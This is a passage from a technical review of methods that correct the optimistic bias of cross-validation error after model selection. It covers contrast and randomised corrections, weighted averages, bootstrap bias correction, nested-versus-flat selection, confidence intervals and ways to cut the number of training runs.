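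| Classifier | Folds | Lowest score | Corrected | Correction divided by optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10 | 43.0% | 57.7% | 2.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 5 | 43.0% | 52.4% | 1.3 |
| Gradient boosting | 10 | 43.2% | 55.2% | 1.8 |
| Gradient boosting | 5 | 42.5% | 51.1% | 1.1 |

Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that folds of only four observations make these classifiers erratic. The factor $\sqrt K-1$ would cause the same problem with larger folds. The correction worked much better for other classifiers. With ten folds, it raised the error estimate for nearest shrunken centroids from 38.4% to 51.1%, perhaps because that classifier's settings were far from equally noisy or independent.

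Guan (2018), in *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error*, allows for the different noise levels directly. Let $w_k$ be the candidate with the lowest loss on fold $k$, and $S_j^{(-k)}$ the average loss of candidate $j$ on the other folds. The *contrast* correction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[S_{w_k}^{(-k)}-S_{w_k}^{(k)}\Big].$$

The bracket measures how much worse a fold's winner does on the other folds, and dividing by $\sqrt K$ scales this difference down to the noise level of the full score. For the three trees, the average bracket is 0.0525 and the correction is 0.023, so the estimate becomes 0.213.

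For a single hold-out set and a fixed list of candidates, Guan proves that the remaining bias shrinks faster than the noise. The proof requires every candidate to be either practically tied with the best or clearly worse. When a candidate falls between these cases, the correction is too large, because a gap big enough to determine the winner on all the data may be too small to determine it on one fold. For example, with two candidates whose risks are 10 points apart, independent Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, and five folds, the optimism is 0.5 points, but the contrast correction averages 1.7 and Tibshirani and Tibshirani's averages 1.5.

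Guan's second method adds noise to the scores. It assumes that the errors in the candidates' scores are jointly normal and draws a random vector $z$ with the same covariances. It selects the candidate with the lowest $S_j+\sqrt\alpha\,z_j$ and estimates that candidate's risk by $S_j-z_j/\sqrt\alpha$. The two sets of noisy scores are independent because the covariance from $z$ cancels the covariance from $S$, so the estimate has no optimism. With a small $\alpha$ (Guan uses 0.1), the added noise barely affects the selection but makes each estimate very noisy, so Guan averages over 100 draws. The full method adds a little more noise to both sets. The average estimates the risk of selecting by the noisy scores, which gave about the same test error as ordinary selection in the simulations.

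In those simulations, Guan used 5-fold cross-validation to tune a penalised logistic regression on 100 examples. With 2,000 features and no signal, the lowest cross-validation error averaged 44.5%, the contrast estimate 49.1% and the randomised estimate 49.4%. With ten features that all carried signal, the true error was 9.0%, the lowest cross-validation error 7.1% and the contrast estimate 9.9%. The models selected by the randomised method had a true error of 8.8%, which it estimated as 8.6%. Both methods estimate the risk of the models trained during cross-validation, so they don't account for refitting the chosen model on all the data.

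### Weighted averages and the bootstrap

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, replace the lowest score by a weighted average of all the scores,

$$\sum_{j=1}^M \hat p_j\,S_j ,$$

where $\hat p_j$ is the estimated probability that candidate $j$ would win on a new data set. If the three trees have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the estimate is $0.3(0.22)+0.6(0.19)+0.1(0.25)=0.205$. Bernau and colleagues compute the probabilities from a multivariate normal distribution centred on the observed scores. They use repeated random splits instead of K folds, because they know of no convincing way to estimate the variances from K folds.

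Centring the distribution on the observed scores makes the correction too small. A candidate whose score was low by luck gets too high a probability of winning again, so the weights favour low scores. The effect appears in four cancer data sets where Bernau and colleagues replaced the true classes with coin tosses, making the true error about 50%. On each data set, they tuned one classifier and, separately, chose among seven. The table averages these eight cases, with 80% of the data used for training.

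| Estimate | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 46.0% | 44.0–46.9% |
| Weighted average | 47.7% | 46.2–48.4% |
| Nested | 49.9% | 49.2–50.5% |
| Tibshirani and Tibshirani | 54.1% | 53.2–55.8% |

With the real classes, the weighted average was within 1.5 points of the nested estimate in most cases. Bernau and colleagues also count it as an advantage that a weighted average always lies within the range of the candidates' scores, while a nested estimate can fall outside it. Suppose two fixed models have error rates of 10% and 30% on one half of the data and 30% and 10% on the other, so both score 20%. Choosing the better model on one half and testing it on the other gives 30% both times. Bernau and colleagues call such results absurd, but they are a form of noise. The same procedure gives estimates that are too low on other data sets, and its estimates are right on average.

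The *bootstrap bias correction* of Tsamardinos and colleagues resembles nested cross-validation more closely. It starts from a table of held-out losses, with one row per example and one column per candidate.

1. Draw 200 rows at random with replacement. Some rows come up several times, and about 73 of the 200 don't come up at all.
2. Find the candidate with the lowest average loss on the drawn rows.
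3. Record its average loss on the rows left out.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and average the recorded losses.

Bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation repeats the selection on bootstrap samples of the held-out predictions, without training any more models. In experiments by Tsamardinos et al. (2018), its bias was similar to that of nested cross-validation and its variance was smaller. They also use the bootstrap to drop clearly inferior candidates before cross-validation has finished, which typically makes the procedure two to five times as fast.

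The bootstrap estimate tends to be too high when the candidates really differ. A bootstrap sample repeats rows, so an average over it is about as noisy as an average over half as many independent examples, and the wrong candidate wins too often. With two candidates 5 points apart and scores with a standard deviation of 4 points, this adds about 0.4 points to the estimate.

The bootstrap estimate can also be too low, because the left-out rows come from the same fold-trained models as the drawn ones. In an extreme case, the candidate that tosses a coin each time it is trained is compared with a fixed rule that has a 45% error rate, using five large folds. The lowest score averages 38.1%, but the selected procedure has an expected risk of 47.5% once it is refitted. The bootstrap estimate also averages 38.1%. If three of the five fold-trained models came out right, for example, the drawn rows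 and the left-out rows both show an error of 40%. Nested cross-validation gives 47.5% on average, because it trains the winner again before testing it.

A variant that draws whole folds instead of single examples also gives 47.5% here, because each left-out fold has its own coin toss. Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) introduced it to save computing time in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML*. It processes $K$ rows instead of $n$, a hundredfold reduction for 1,000 examples in ten folds. The paper gives this as tenfold, apparently an arithmetic error. But with five folds there are only 126 different draws, so the distribution is coarse.

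### Choosing a classifier without nesting

Nested cross-validation can also help choose between methods that each need tuning. The analyst computes a nested estimate for each method and picks the method with the lowest. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared this with the "flat" approach, which needs less computation because it compares the methods by their lowest scores from tuning. They used 12 classification methods on 115 data sets, with six random splits into halves for training and testing.

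Flat and nested selection chose the same method 62% of the time, or 71% when the candidates were only random forests, gradient boosting and one type of support vector machine. Where the choices differed, the accuracies on the test half were usually close. Wainer and Cawley call a difference irrelevant if it is smaller than the typical error of the nested estimate. The average difference was 0.4 points below that threshold. Always using a random forest differed from nested selection by 1.1 points more than the threshold, so selecting a method was worthwhile, but flat selection was enough.

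The result depends on flat scores being similarly optimistic for all the methods. All 12 methods had at most three settings to tune. Gradient boosting, which had the most settings of the three leading methods, ranked third on average by nested estimates but first by flat scores. Flat selection would often wrongly favour Cawley and Talbot's flexible kernel, which had one setting per feature. Wainer and Cawley therefore limit their advice to users who want a good classifier for one problem, and exclude researchers who want to show that one method is better than another.

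The flat score is an optimistic estimate of the chosen classifier's risk, even when it leads to the right choice. Separate nested estimates for 12 methods only partly correct this, because selecting the lowest of the 12 introduces optimism again. To remove the remaining optimism, the analyst can have the inner loop choose among all combinations of method and settings, so that the outer folds also test the choice of method.

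### Intervals for the estimated risk

The simplest interval treats the 200 outer losses as independent and runs from about 14.5% to 25.5% for a nested estimate of 20%. Like the simple interval for an ordinary score, it is usually too narrow, and the dependence between the losses is hard to estimate. As Baygin and colleagues note, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no variance estimate computed from a single K-fold run is unbiased for every data source.

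The bootstrap correction gives an interval without extra training by taking the range of the middle 95% of the recorded losses. Tsamardinos and colleagues found these intervals accurate or somewhat too wide. Excess width is expected because each recorded loss averages only about 73 examples. For one candidate with independent losses, the interval is about 1.3 times as wide as necessary. Guan also uses the bootstrap and widens the interval slightly to allow for remaining bias. In the classification simulations, intervals designed to contain the true error 90% of the time did so 87% to 97% of the time.

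Paraschakis and colleagues compared nine interval methods on simulated data and 11 real data sets, with 50 or 500 training examples. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The bootstrap correction and its whole-fold variant performed best on coverage, tightness and running time. Two of the four authors had helped invent the bootstrap correction, and three worked for the company whose software produced the candidate models, so an independent comparison would be useful.

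Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani use the name "nested cross-validation" for a method with another purpose. It computes an interval for the risk of one candidate fixed in advance, and its inner loop selects nothing. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, describe how it works. For each outer fold $k$, let $\hat s_k$ be the candidate's cross-validation score on the other $K-1$ folds. Train the candidate on those folds, and let $\hat t_k$ and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ be the mean and variance of its losses on fold $k$. The mean squared error of the score is then estimated by

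$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\left[(\hat s_k-\hat t_k)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma_k^2}{v}\right].$$

The squared difference includes both the score's error and the noise from testing on fold $k$. Subtracting $\hat\sigma_k^2/v$ removes the test noise, and the remainder determines the width of the interval. The method also corrects for the smaller training sets.

Bates and colleagues suggest averaging over 200 random divisions into folds, which takes 3,000 training runs per candidate with five folds. Applying the interval to the winner of an ordinary cross-validation would not remove the optimism caused by selection. Accounting for selection would require treating the whole selection procedure as the candidate. With 20 candidates and five inner folds, each of the 3,000 runs would then become 101 runs, 100 to choose the winner and one to refit it, for a total of 303,000.

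### Fewer training runs

Nested cross-validation can reuse trained models if the inner folds are the remaining outer folds. With five outer folds, a model trained without folds 1 and 2 can be scored on fold 2 when fold 1 is the outer fold, and on fold 1 when fold 2 is. Each candidate then needs ten models that leave out two folds and five that leave out one. The five are also used to select the final model. For 20 candidates, the estimate and the final model together take 301 training runs instead of 606, but the inner training sets shrink from 128 examples to 120.

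For ridge regression and similar methods, Cao and Stringer avoid retraining altogether. The predictions of these methods are a fixed matrix $H$ times the observed outcomes, $\hat y=Hy$. If $I$ is any set of examples, the prediction errors of the model trained without them are

$$(1-H_{II})^{-1}(y_I-\hat y_I),$$

where $H_{II}$ is the part of $H$ that belongs to those examples and 1 stands for the identity matrix. A single fit thus gives the errors for every fold and every pair of folds. Cao and Stringer use this for the intervals of Bates and colleagues, but the same errors are all that ordinary nested selection needs. Choosing among 20 ridge penalties would take 20 fits, plus some matrix algebra. The shortcut requires squared loss, a penalty that stays the same at every training size, and features chosen without looking at the outcomes.

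Other methods need a smaller search. Baygin and colleagues consider five settings with four values each, which makes 1,024 candidates and 51,210 runs with ten outer and five inner folds. Trying 100 random combinations instead reduces this to 5,010 runs. Feature selection, and any search that uses earlier scores to choose the next candidate, must start afresh in each outer training set, or information from the outer folds would leak into the selection. *RobustModelMaker* (Barnard, 2026) presents software that repeats both feature selection and tuning inside every outer fold.

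Both loops must also keep related records together. Baygin and colleagues give the example of 600 brain recordings from 30 people. If the model is meant for new people, all recordings from one person belong in the same fold, and the sample size for judging precision is closer to 30 than to 600. They think nesting adds little if the analyst fixed every setting before seeing the data, or has a large test set and uses it only once, after all choices are final.
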